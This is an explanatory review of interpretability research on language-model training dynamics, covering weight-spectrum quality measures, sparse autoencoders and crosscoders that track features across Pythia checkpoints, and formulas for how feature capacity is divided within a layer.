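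Two eigenvalues of a fully random symmetric matrix rarely lie close together, an effect called repulsion. In their theory, structure in the matrix weakens this repulsion, whose strength is written κ. For a 100 × 100 matrix divided into 10 × 10 blocks, κ is 100 with no structure, about 9 if only the blocks on the diagonal are nonzero, and 0 if only the diagonal entries are. The eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law when κ is infinite, and their distribution has heavier tails when κ is lower, even if no individual weight is extreme.

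Hodgkinson and colleagues reproduced the six phases in the small AlexNet by varying the batch size, with the training loss below 0.01 in every case. They fitted the first three phases with an infinite κ and attributed the spikes to correlations. The last three phases needed κ values of 5.5, 1.9 and 0.001. These fits show that one family of curves can describe all six shapes, but they don't show that repulsion caused the shapes. Hodgkinson and colleagues call it premature to link κ precisely to performance on new data.

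### Vision and language models behave differently

Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, attempt that link. They derive a score, called free energy, for the weights of a network's final layer. If the layer has m outputs and c sets the expected scale of its weights, the score is:

```
free energy = c/(2m) × Σ s_i²  −  1/(2m) × Σ ln(s_i²)  +  ½ ln(2π/c)
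```

A lower score is better. The first term penalises large singular values and the second penalises values near zero. When c is chosen to minimise the score, the score depends only on the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of the squared singular values. This ratio is lowest when the singular values are all equal, so an even spectrum scores best, but a network with one usually can't fit its training data.

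Wilson and colleagues then fitted the 2025 distribution to spectra throughout training. The fit has a second parameter, β, which controls how quickly the tail dies away. They call κ/β the "heaviness" and calculate an optimal value for it. The two types of model behaved differently:

| Model | During training | Relation to test error |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, an image classifier | κ stayed nearly constant and κ/β fell | Error was lowest when κ/β reached the optimum |
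| Pythia-1B and Pythia-12B | κ/β reached the optimum early and κ kept rising | Error fell as κ rose |

For ResNet50, the match with the optimum largely follows from how Wilson and colleagues set c. They use the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error, which under their formulas makes the optimal κ/β equal to its fitted value at that epoch. They report that the correlation for vision models becomes very poor if c comes from each epoch's own weights. Finding the epoch with the lowest test error requires test data, so this version of the score can't be used to decide when to stop a new run.

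The parameter names can also be misleading. At a given κ, κ/β is proportional to the average squared singular value when the smallest singular value is near zero, so "heaviness" then largely measures the size of the weights, as the norm already does. If κ rises while κ/β stays fixed, the spectrum moves closer to the Marchenko-Pastur law. By this fit, Pythia's output matrices improved as their spectra became more like those of random matrices, which doesn't support a simple rule that heavier tails are better.

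The Pythia results don't depend on choosing c from test error. The correlation between free energy and test loss was at least 0.965 in both models, but any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly. Comparisons between finished models are more informative. The correlation between free energy and accuracy was −0.71 across many image models, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models each, the last two correlations are not statistically significant at the 5% level, and the models also differ in size, which itself affects accuracy.

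The choice of matrix can reverse the result. In most layers of Pythia-12B, the free energy of the query and key weights rose as the model improved. The distribution also fitted well when Wilson and colleagues trained an image classifier on randomly permuted labels. A spectrum can therefore fit the theory even when the network has learned nothing that would help it classify new images.

### Confounding by size and training method

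Comparisons between models mix differences in quality with differences in depth, width and training settings. Wilson and colleagues tested this by analysing two generations of published weights for standard image models. The rank correlation between α and accuracy was −0.70 in the older ResNets, as the theory predicts, but +0.40 in the newer ones. The correlation for the squared norm went from −1.00 to +0.50. The relation in the older models may have reflected their shared training method more than a general link between spectra and quality.

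Across all the newer image models without dropout or transformer layers, the correlation between α and accuracy was +0.58, so models with lighter tails tended to be more accurate. In synthetic experiments, Liu found no consistent relationship between the heaviness of the tails and test error.

He and colleagues avoid comparisons between models by following a single matrix through training. They trained three translation transformers with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters on English and Chinese text, and propose stopping when this difference is largest:

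```
C / √(number of eigenvalues in the tail)  −  Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of the fit
```

They estimate the constant C by simulation. They chose the value matrix of the first attention layer because its tail was the most pronounced and changed the most smoothly. They divide training into three stages (large early changes, stabilisation of a heavy tail, and a final plateau) and place the best stopping point late in the second.

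This rule is not ready to replace a validation set. The difference can grow just because the fit uses fewer eigenvalues. Going from 100 eigenvalues to 25 doubles the first term. Confirming that the difference has peaked also requires further training. All three models learned the same task from the same data with nearly the same settings. A convincing test would fix the matrix and the rule in advance, apply them to other tasks, and compare the chosen checkpoints with those selected by validation loss.

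### The same function with different spectra

A good measure of quality should give the same score to two networks that compute the same function. Norms fail this test, as Mason-Williams and colleagues point out, because rescaling input and output weights can change the norms without changing the function. The same rescaling makes fixed activation cut-offs unreliable. It leaves α unchanged, unless the scaling differs between neurons and so alters the shape of the spectrum.

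Attention layers allow even more freedom. Liu notes that when two matrices A and B act one after the other, replacing them with SA and BS⁻¹ for any invertible S leaves their product unchanged, but the spectrum of SA can take almost any shape. The value and output matrices within an attention head are such a pair, so the matrix that He and colleagues monitor can change without affecting the model's output. α therefore can't be a property of the function alone, though it may still describe the weights an optimiser usually finds.

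Mason-Williams and colleagues also tested what happens when the directions change. They trained 100 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, with average accuracy of 96.8% and an average α between 3.8 and 4.8 in every layer. Then they replaced one layer at a time, either with its own weights from before training or with new random weights from the same distribution:

| Layer replaced | Change in accuracy with original random weights | With new random weights |
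|---|---|---|
| 1 | −39.9 points | −86.9 points |
| 2 | −6.3 | −86.7 |
| 3 | −1.9 | −86.6 |
| 4 | −1.4 | −87.4 |
| 5 | −1.7 | −87.0 |
| 6 | −7.0 | −86.8 |

The two kinds of random weights had similar values of α, mostly far above 6, but very different effects. The other layers had learned to work with the original random directions, and a spectrum doesn't include directions. Using α to identify the replaced layers as untrained is reasonable, but a layer that looks untrained may still do what the network needs. The replacements also weren't perfectly equivalent to the trained layers, since the loss rose by about 0.3 even where accuracy hardly changed.

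Another experiment fixed the singular values and trained only the directions. Networks with α held at 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 all reached about 90% accuracy, so the supposedly good range of 2 to 6 gave no advantage. The gap to 96.8% may still mean that adjusting the singular values helps. Initialisation also influenced the final α, which could partly explain why so many trained models fall between 2 and 6.

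### What a spectrum can show about capacity

If only 50 of a matrix's singular values are nonzero, its output can vary in at most 50 independent directions. Eigenvalues beyond those of both shuffled copies show that the weights favour particular directions for some reason other than neuron size, and comparing checkpoints shows when this begins.

How much a direction contributes to the output depends on both its singular value and the typical size of the inputs along it, so a large singular value doesn't mean that the network uses that direction much. If the matrix stretches one direction by 10 but inputs have a typical size of 0.01 along it, the output is 0.1. A direction with a singular value of 1 and typical inputs of 5 contributes fifty times as much. The bulk may also contain directions that matter for rare text, so it isn't necessarily noise. To check, one can measure how strongly the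 probe set activates each direction, then remove directions and see how the loss changes.

The number of directions can also differ from the number of features. In the toy model from the first section, a network could give two features a dimension each and drop the other three, or fit all five into two dimensions. If the columns of a matrix are the feature directions, its singular values are 1 and 1 in the first case and 1.58 and 1.58 in the second. Stable rank and effective rank are exactly 2 in both cases, although the first matrix represents two features and the second represents five.

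## Tracking learned features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Counting the features a network represents requires estimating each feature's direction, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Neither a singular value spectrum nor a neuron's activation frequency gives this count.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder usually reads the residual stream after one layer of a model whose weights stay fixed. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, describe the standard calculation, which in simplified notation is:

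```
latent i         f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + a_i)
reconstruction   x'  = b + Σ f_i d_i
loss             ‖x − x'‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖
```

The encoder weights e_i and the bias a_i determine when latent i fires, and the decoder vector d_i is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vector b is a constant offset. The first part of the loss measures reconstruction error. The second part, the sparsity penalty, increases with each active latent, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each vector from only a few latents. Without the factor ‖d_i‖, the autoencoder could halve the penalty by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Xu and colleagues prevent this by keeping every decoder vector at length 1.

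The penalty also makes active latents activate too weakly. Suppose b is zero and x equals one decoder vector of length 1. The loss is then (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the latent's activation is 0.9 instead of 1. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a standard autoencoder on Pythia-70M could lose about 25% of the activations' magnitude this way.

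Other designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its value is below that threshold.

Whoever trains the autoencoder chooses how many latents it has, so this number isn't a count of the model's features. Following which features are present at each checkpoint is more informative, but it requires matching latents across checkpoints.

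### Three ways to match latents

The latents of separately trained autoencoders don't correspond by index, so the simplest way to track a feature is to pair each decoder vector with the most similar one at the next checkpoint. Chance matches are weak. In a stream with 768 coordinates, the best match among 98,304 random directions typically has a cosine of only about 0.16. But a feature can keep its meaning while its direction rotates, which would make it look as if one feature had disappeared and another had appeared. Comparing which probe-set tokens activate each latent avoids this problem. Neither comparison can match a feature that one of the autoencoders failed to learn.

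Xu and colleagues' method, SAE-Track, starts each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one and continues training on the new checkpoint's activations. Later autoencoders need less than a twentieth of the usual number of training steps and can train alongside the language model. Xu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem that one step of gradient descent with learning rate η moves an activation vector by at most ηLG, where G is the maximum length of the gradient and L is the most that activations change per unit of change in the weights. But most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so the total change between them can be up to 1,000 times as large. The theorem also doesn't rule out a latent switching to a different feature.

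A crosscoder gives each latent a single activation for all the checkpoints it trains on.

| Method | What links the checkpoints | Usable during a run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder similarity | Similar directions | Yes | Rotation looks like one feature replacing another |
| Starting from the previous autoencoder | The latent's number | Yes | A latent can switch to another feature |
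| Crosscoder | A shared activation | No | Cost grows with the number of checkpoints |

### What SAE-Track found

Xu and colleagues applied SAE-Track to Pythia and GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their main results come from layer 4 of Pythia-410M. They distinguish token-level latents, which respond mostly to one token such as "century", from concept-level latents, which respond to related tokens such as "authentication" and "getRole()". Token-level latents were present before training, while concept-level ones formed gradually, some of them between steps 5,000 and 11,000. In a sample of 256 latents, some kept their meaning, some began as noise and gained a meaning, and others changed meaning.

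An autoencoder can find token-level latents at step 0, before the model has learned anything. The untrained residual stream already contains each token's random embedding, so vectors for the same token resemble one another. A change in a latent's meaning is also ambiguous, because either the model's feature changed or the autoencoder reused the latent for something else.

To measure how features form, Xu and colleagues took the tokens in context that activated each latent most strongly at the final checkpoint, typically 25 of them. They then followed the model's activations for the same tokens through training:

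```
progress = mean cosine among these vectors − mean cosine among random vectors
```

This measure rose smoothly for most latents. It uses the model's own activations, so it doesn't depend on how well the earlier autoencoders learned. However, it can't detect features that existed early on and then faded, because the tokens are chosen at the final checkpoint.

Decoder directions kept moving even after the latents' meanings had settled. Xu and colleagues report that the overall convergence of features is not just a product of their method, but some of the remaining movement could come from the autoencoder's additional training. One could measure this by continuing to train an autoencoder on an unchanged checkpoint for the same number of steps and seeing how far its directions move.

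### How decoder norms show a feature appearing, rotating or fading

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. They used all 20 checkpoints before step 10,000 and 12 later ones. Their main crosscoders covered the middle layers of Pythia-160M, with up to 98,304 latents, and of Pythia-6.9B, with 32,768. Training used 800 million tokens of text and worked as follows:

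1. Run the same text through every checkpoint c and collect the activation vectors x_c for each token.
2. Apply a separate encoder to each x_c and add the results to get one activation f_i per latent.
3. Reconstruct each x_c from these shared activations, using a separate set of decoder vectors d_i,c for each checkpoint.
4. Add up the reconstruction errors and a sparsity penalty that depends on f_i × ‖d_i,c‖.

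If a feature is absent at some checkpoint, a long decoder vector there would worsen the reconstruction and add to the penalty, so training shrinks it. The length of the decoder vector, or decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present, and its direction shows whether the feature has rotated. Here is a made-up latent in two dimensions:

| Step | Decoder vector | Norm | Cosine with previous row | Interpretation |
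|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | (0.04, −0.03) | 0.05 | – | Almost absent |
| 2,000 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 0 | Has appeared |
| 20,000 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.8 | Has rotated by 37 degrees |
| 143,000 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 1.0 | Is fading |

The vector at step 512 is too short for its direction to mean much, so its cosine of 0 with the vector at step 2,000 isn't evidence of rotation. Ge and colleagues report that most features turn sharply around step 1,000, with nearly orthogonal directions before and after. But they calculated this for features that emerge during training, which mostly had small norms before step 1,000, so the sharp turn may just show that these features had not yet formed. The slower rotation they found later in training is more convincing.

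They checked the decoder norms with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from one checkpoint's activations whether a latent fires. The probes' loss had an average correlation of −0.87 with the norm, so latents were easier to predict where their norms were larger. The labels came from the crosscoder, so the correlation supports using the norm as a measure of strength but doesn't show that each latent matches a real feature.

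If one checkpoint's activation vectors are three times as long as another's, the same relative error adds nine times as much to the reconstruction loss. Rescaling every checkpoint's activations to the same average length before training prevents a few checkpoints from dominating the loss.

### When features appeared in Pythia

Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some existed at initialisation, dropped and recovered suddenly around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, rose either abruptly or gradually, and peaked at various later times. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents were present from the start.

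The model's predictions came close to the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs before most of the new features formed. Ge and colleagues conclude that training has a statistical phase followed by a feature-learning phase. This is plausible, but a crosscoder detects only sparse features. It could miss knowledge that the network spreads over many directions, so the early phase may involve more representation learning than the crosscoder shows.

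Most of the features that emerged during training had decoder norms above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, the share of checkpoints at which a feature appears can differ widely from the share of training it lasts. A feature present from step 14,000 to the end appears at 12 of the 32 checkpoints, or 38%, but lasts for 90% of training. One present only from step 1,000 to step 9,000 appears at 28% of the checkpoints but lasts for 6% of training.

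In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which fire when a token recurs and help the model predict what followed it last time, usually appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Latents that respond to a particular context, such as a critic's review, appeared over a similar period. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 latents. More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so peak time accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complexity.

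### Connecting features to behaviour

A latent's presence doesn't show that the model uses it. For each latent, Ge and colleagues therefore estimated its effect on a measure m of task performance:

```
effect of latent i ≈ (f_i on the original text − f_i on the altered text) × ∂m/∂f_i
```

In a test of subject-verb agreement, for example, the altered text changes a plural subject to a singular one, and m compares the scores of the two verb forms. The gradient can change with the latent's activation, so Ge and colleagues averaged it over ten points between the latent's activations on the two texts.

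For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns became important first. Latents that mark the phrase between subject and verb, or the end of that phrase, became important later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different times. The model therefore seems to have changed how it solved the task during training.

Removing a few dozen of the most important latents disrupted performance on all the tasks tested. Keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore performance on all but one task, which requires completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The main text describes the selected components as sufficient in general, but the appendix states that this task also needs other features.

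*Crosscoding Through Time* measured effects in a similar way, using crosscoders with 16,384 latents on two or three checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens (roughly steps 60 to 2,000). This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that many features begin to form around step 1,000.

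For each latent, the paper divides the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of the absolute effects at all checkpoints. A latent for "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have made it look stable. These shares don't show how large the effects are, since a latent with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others has a 100% share at that checkpoint. The paper therefore selects the ten latents with the largest effects at each checkpoint before comparing shares.

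Replacing activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the model's loss by less than 0.2. The paper describes this increase as small, but 0.2 corresponds to 22% higher perplexity, so the reconstructions can still leave out information that the model uses.

### Applying a final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

Training an autoencoder on the last checkpoint and applying it to the earlier ones avoids the need for matching. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) did this with 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They used only the activation vector of the last token in each of 26,074 exam questions. Their TopK autoencoder had 512 latents and k = 1, so exactly one latent fired per question. They chose these settings because the resulting labels were the most accurate.

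A language model labelled each latent based on ten questions that strongly activated it. The model then predicted which of ten new questions activated the latent, five of which did. Sawmya and colleagues kept latents with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9. That threshold allowed one false positive but no missed activations. They then grouped the latents by subject, such as physics or law, based on how similar each label was to the subject's name.

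| Training steps | Concepts active |
|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | Below 3% |
| At 5,000 | Up 19.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 55.9 points |
| At 143,000 | Above 99% |

Concepts in physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while those in history, biology, chemistry and business showed none until about step 10,000. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the curves as a gradual accumulation of knowledge and suggest that the dip might come from features reorganising.

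The design makes low activity at early checkpoints likely even if the model already represents these subjects. The autoencoder learned the directions of the final checkpoint, so it can miss a feature that had a different direction earlier. In another of the paper's experiments, autoencoders trained on layers 10 and 15 were active mainly around those layers, which suggests that activity falls as the activations become less like those the autoencoder was trained on. One could test for the same effect over time by training an autoencoder on step 20,000 and applying it to later checkpoints. If its concepts seemed to disappear as training continued, the original curve would be largely an artefact.

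Sawmya and colleagues also compared final models of different sizes, after rotating each smaller model's activations to match those of the 12-billion-parameter model. Fewer than 5% of concepts were active in the 160-million-parameter model and about 95% in the 410-million-parameter one. They take this as a sign that storing the concepts requires a minimum capacity. But a small model could represent the concepts in ways that rotation doesn't align with the large model's representations. A fairer test would train a separate subject classifier on each model's activations.

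### Logging the autoencoder's own training

Before interpreting a change in latents, one has to know whether the autoencoder trained properly. Chaudhry and colleagues use definitions equivalent to these, where ε is a very small positive number:

```
active latents per token = average number of latents with |f_i| > ε

dead share    = latents with |f_i| ≤ ε throughout the window / all latents

recovery rate = latents dead in the previous window but active in this one
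                / latents dead in the previous window
```

Chaudhry and colleagues use a window of 10,000 training steps, which covers 10 to 50 million tokens. If tokens were independent, a latent that stayed silent for 10 million of them would, with 95% confidence, fire on at most about one token in 3.3 million. They also record the share of latents that are silent in a single batch, but warn that this share is noisy and often includes features that are rare rather than dead.

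The share of latents that are dead can stay the same even as some recover. If 100 of 1,000 dead latents recover while 100 others die, the share doesn't change, but the recovery rate is 10%. The share also lags behind changes, because a latent that fired once near the start of the window and then died still counts as active. Dead latents are worth counting again at the end of training, with the autoencoder frozen and on held-out text.

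The log should also include a histogram of latent frequencies, plotted as for neurons. With 128 active latents per token out of 131,072, the average frequency is about 0.1%. The training objective can affect the histogram's shape. Ge and colleagues added a penalty that falls most heavily on latents that fire often, so their crosscoders could lack very frequent latents even if the model has such features. Xu and colleagues excluded latents with extremely low activity as meaningless, which may have removed some features of rare text.

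Chaudhry and colleagues also calculate the Gini coefficient and entropy of the firing rates. On Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents and about 128 active per token, the entropy corresponds to about 530 effective latents for a TopK autoencoder and about 1,770 for their own design, the adaptive elastic net. The model is the same in both cases, so the difference reflects how the autoencoders use their latents.

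### Why a dead latent is not a dead neuron

A dead latent is an unused part of the autoencoder, not of the language model. Chaudhry and colleagues demonstrated this on layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents and left the model's weights unchanged:

| Active latents per token | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, adaptive elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive elastic net |
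|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| About 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| About 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the autoencoder reproduces. The adaptive elastic net had far fewer dead latents but worse reconstructions, so having fewer dead latents doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder represents the model better. The TopK autoencoder was trained without the usual methods for reviving dead latents, so 80% dead latents isn't typical of a carefully tuned one.

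Latents can die, meaning they get stuck at zero, in the same way as ReLU neurons. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this is more likely when decoder directions overlap, because a small change in the input can then change which latents give the best sparse reconstruction, and a one-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes. In their synthetic data, few latents died when the true directions were independent, but 97.7% died in a TopK autoencoder with 16 active latents when the directions were nearly parallel.

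The adaptive elastic net adds a penalty on squared activations and adjusts the ordinary penalty separately for each latent. The paper attributes the more even use of latents to stronger penalties on the most active ones, but the adjusted penalty in its formula is weaker for those latents. The squared penalty does increase with activation, so it may explain part of the result.

Adding latents can reduce the number that ever fire. When Sawmya and colleagues doubled their dictionary from 512 to 1,024 latents, the number that fired at any point during training fell from 211 to 122. In a series like SAE-Track, latents that die at one checkpoint may stay dead at later ones, so a rising share of dead latents may come from accumulated failures of the autoencoder rather than a change in the model.

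### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

A larger dictionary often divides one feature among several more specific latents, which is called splitting. Ge and colleagues found that crosscoders can also split a feature over time. Three of their latents responded to long passages of repeated text, but each was present during a different part of training. They then searched for similar latents in crosscoders of different sizes, using a cosine above 0.7 as the criterion:

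| Latents in the crosscoder | Similar latents found |
|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

After step 2,000, almost exactly one of these latents was active at each checkpoint. Counting them separately would therefore give the impression that several features appeared and disappeared, although the model represented much the same thing throughout. Ge and colleagues saw this only rarely, mostly among latents that fire often, and suggest that subtle changes in when the feature fires cause the split. A crosscoder gives each latent one activation for all checkpoints, so it can't represent such a change within a single latent. Before counting features, it makes sense to look for latents with similar directions and non-overlapping lifetimes, and to repeat the analysis with another dictionary size.

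Absorption is a related problem in which a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents its feature. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "snake" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Using a separate latent for each gives a sparsity penalty of 2λ, while a single latent along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "snake" latent that includes "animal", and the "animal" latent then stops firing on snakes. As more specific latents form, the "animal" latent fires less often even if the model represents "animal" just as often. Chaudhry and colleagues mention Matryoshka autoencoders as one remedy. These nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the extra latents, which encourages it to keep general features.

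Autoencoders trained with different random seeds can learn different latents even when their summary statistics match. In Chaudhry and colleagues' TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents for Pythia-70M, explained variance was between 0.759 and 0.760 for all three seeds, but the latents could still differ. To check, one can train two autoencoders or crosscoders with different seeds and pair their latents by how closely their activations agree on the probe set. A feature that appears at about the same step in both is much less likely to be an accident of the autoencoder's training.

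## Calculating how capacity is divided among features

Capacity measures each feature's share of a layer's dimensions, which a dictionary of feature directions doesn't show directly. One can calculate it exactly in toy models, because the features are known, but in a language model the calculation depends on estimated features.

### The formula

Suppose a layer has d dimensions and represents N features. Each feature i has a vector W_i, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as:

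```
C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²
```

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. If no other vector overlaps W_i, the numerator and denominator are equal and the capacity is 1. Each overlap adds to the denominator and lowers the capacity. A feature that the model does not represent has a zero vector, and its capacity is defined as 0.

Elhage and colleagues use a formula that looks different and call the result feature dimensionality:

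```
dimensionality of i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,    where Ŵ_i = W_i / ‖W_i‖
```

Multiplying the top and bottom by ‖W_i‖² turns the numerator into ‖W_i‖⁴, which is (W_i · W_i)², and each term of the denominator into (W_i · W_j)². The two quantities are therefore identical.

Here are three ways to fit three features into a plane, using vectors of length 1:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Capacities | Total |
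|---|---|---|---|
| Three vectors 120 degrees apart | 1 / (1 + ¼ + ¼) for each | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 2 |
| Two vectors at right angles, third feature absent | 1 / (1 + 0) for the first two | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| An opposite pair and a vector at right angles to it | 1 / (1 + 1 + 0) for the pair, 1 / (1 + 0 + 0) for the third | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 2 |

The total is the same in every row, so only the individual values show how the arrangements differ.

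### When the total falls short

The total can't exceed the rank of W, but it can be lower. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) have capacities of 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5, which add up to 1.83, less than the rank of 2. The third vector lies between the other two, so the vectors are concentrated along one diagonal.

Scherlis and colleagues prove that total capacity reaches d only if the feature vectors form groups at right angles to one another and the matrix of vectors in each group has equal nonzero singular values. Within such a group, a feature's capacity is proportional to the squared length of its vector. For example, two opposite vectors with lengths 2 and 1 have capacities of 0.8 and 0.2.

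A short proof of the upper limit also leads to a rival definition. Let G be the table of all dot products, WᵀW, and let e_i be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Let P be the projection onto the row space of W, which leaves every column of G unchanged. Then:

```
C_i = (e_i · G e_i)² / ‖G e_i‖² = (P e_i · G e_i)² / ‖G e_i‖² ≤ ‖P e_i‖²
```

Scherlis and colleagues propose the values ‖P e_i‖² as an alternative measure of capacity. These values always add up to the rank of W, and in the crowded example they are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. They are the same kind of quantity as the leverage used to find neurons that Muon starves, but computed for features.

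The capacities in this version add up to the full rank, but they can change abruptly. Two features with the vector (1, 0) get 1/2 each. If one vector changes to (1, 0.001), both capacities jump to 1, while the ordinary capacities stay close to 1/2. The ordinary formula is safer for estimated directions because they always contain some error.

### What half a dimension means

For uncorrelated features with equal variance, C_i is also the share of a feature's variation that a linear readout along its own direction can explain. Other decoders may recover much more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, gives an example with two features in one dimension. Their vectors are 1 and −1, and each feature is present independently with probability p.

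Both features have a capacity of 1/2, and a linear readout explains half the variation of each, whatever the value of p. A ReLU readout makes errors only when both features are present, and at p = 1% it explains 99% of the variation. A capacity of 1/2 therefore doesn't mean that the network has lost half the information.

The formula also does not depend on the sign of an overlap. If both vectors are 1 instead of 1 and −1, the capacities are still 1/2, but no decoder can determine which feature is present. A record of capacities should therefore include the signed dot products of the features that overlap most.

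Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that papers discuss under the name of capacity:

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Overcompleteness ratio | Features per dimension, such as 2.5 for five features in a plane |
| Feature capacity | C_i, with its limit on the total |
| Welch bound | A lower limit on the largest overlap (ignoring sign) between unit vectors. For five in a plane the limit is 0.61, although the best arrangement only gets down to 0.81 |
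| Linear-access width | The dimensions needed for one linear map to read any k active features, which grows roughly with k² |
| Sparse-recovery width | The dimensions needed when the decoder searches for a sparse solution, which grows roughly with k |
| Information-theoretic capacity | The number of distinguishable messages at a given precision |
| Computational capacity | How many functions of a given kind a layer can compute, as opposed to store |

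These measures can give very different numbers for the same layer. For example, two coordinates between −1 and 1, readable in steps of 0.01, carry about 15 bits, but their total feature capacity is at most 2. Of the measures listed, only feature capacity has a separate value for each feature, so it is the one that can describe how capacity is divided among them.

### The allocation rule

If moving a little capacity from feature A to feature B would lower the loss, the current allocation isn't the best one. At the best allocation, all features that share dimensions must therefore benefit equally from a little more capacity. Scherlis and colleagues write this marginal benefit as −∂L/∂C_i and derive three cases, where λ is the common level:

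```
ignored     C_i = 0        marginal benefit ≤ λ
shared      0 < C_i < 1    marginal benefit = λ
dedicated   C_i = 1        marginal benefit ≥ λ
```

The argument assumes that more capacity never raises the loss and that some set of vectors can produce every allocation within the limits.

The curvature of the loss as a function of capacity determines whether features should share a dimension. Suppose one dimension is available for two identical features. If the first half-dimension lowers a feature's loss by 6 and the second half by 2, sharing the dimension equally lowers the total loss by 12, while dedicating it to one feature lowers the total by 8. If the first half lowers the loss by 2 and the second by 6, sharing lowers the total by 4 and dedicating lowers it by 8. Sharing is therefore better when returns to capacity diminish, and dedicating the dimension to one feature is better when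 they increase.

Scherlis and colleagues worked this out exactly for a network that has to compute Σ v_i x_i² with too few neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of its inputs. The coefficient v_i is the feature's importance. All features are independent, with mean zero, variance 1 and the same kurtosis k, which here is 3 for a Gaussian. For k above 3, the best allocation is:

```
C_i = (k − 1)/(k − 3) × v_i/t − 2/(k − 3),    limited to the range 0 to 1
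```

One chooses t so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. A feature is dedicated if v_i is at least t and ignored if v_i is at most 2t/(k − 1). When k is 3 or less, the most important features each get a dimension and the rest get nothing.

Rarer features have higher kurtosis. If a feature is present with probability p and its values are then uniform around zero, k = 1.8/p. Here is the best allocation for four features in two dimensions:

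| Importance | Present at least 60% of the time (k ≤ 3) | Present 16% (k = 11) | Present 1.8% (k = 101) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.68 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 0.52 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

The curvature causes this change. At k = 11, the first small amount of capacity given to a feature lowers its loss 25 times as fast as the last, so spreading capacity among features is worthwhile. At k = 3, the two rates are equal.

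In this table, all features become rarer together. Making just one feature rarer has a different effect, because errors on it then matter less often. Elhage and colleagues tested this with five features in a plane, each present 5% of the time. At equal frequencies, the feature vectors formed a regular pentagon, and each feature had a capacity of 2/5. When one feature occurred more often, the other vectors moved away from its vector. When it occurred less often, they moved closer to it, and at a low enough frequency the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs. The four paired features then had a capacity of 1/2 each, and the rare one had 0.

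In the example with vectors 1 and −1, importance and frequency together determine whether sharing is better than ignoring the second feature. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, and errors on the second count I times as much as errors on the first. If the network ignores the second feature and always predicts zero for it, the average loss is I × p. If it keeps both, the average loss is (1 + I) × p², because errors occur only when both are present. Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below I/(1 + I), which is 50% for equal importance but only about 9% if I is 0.1.

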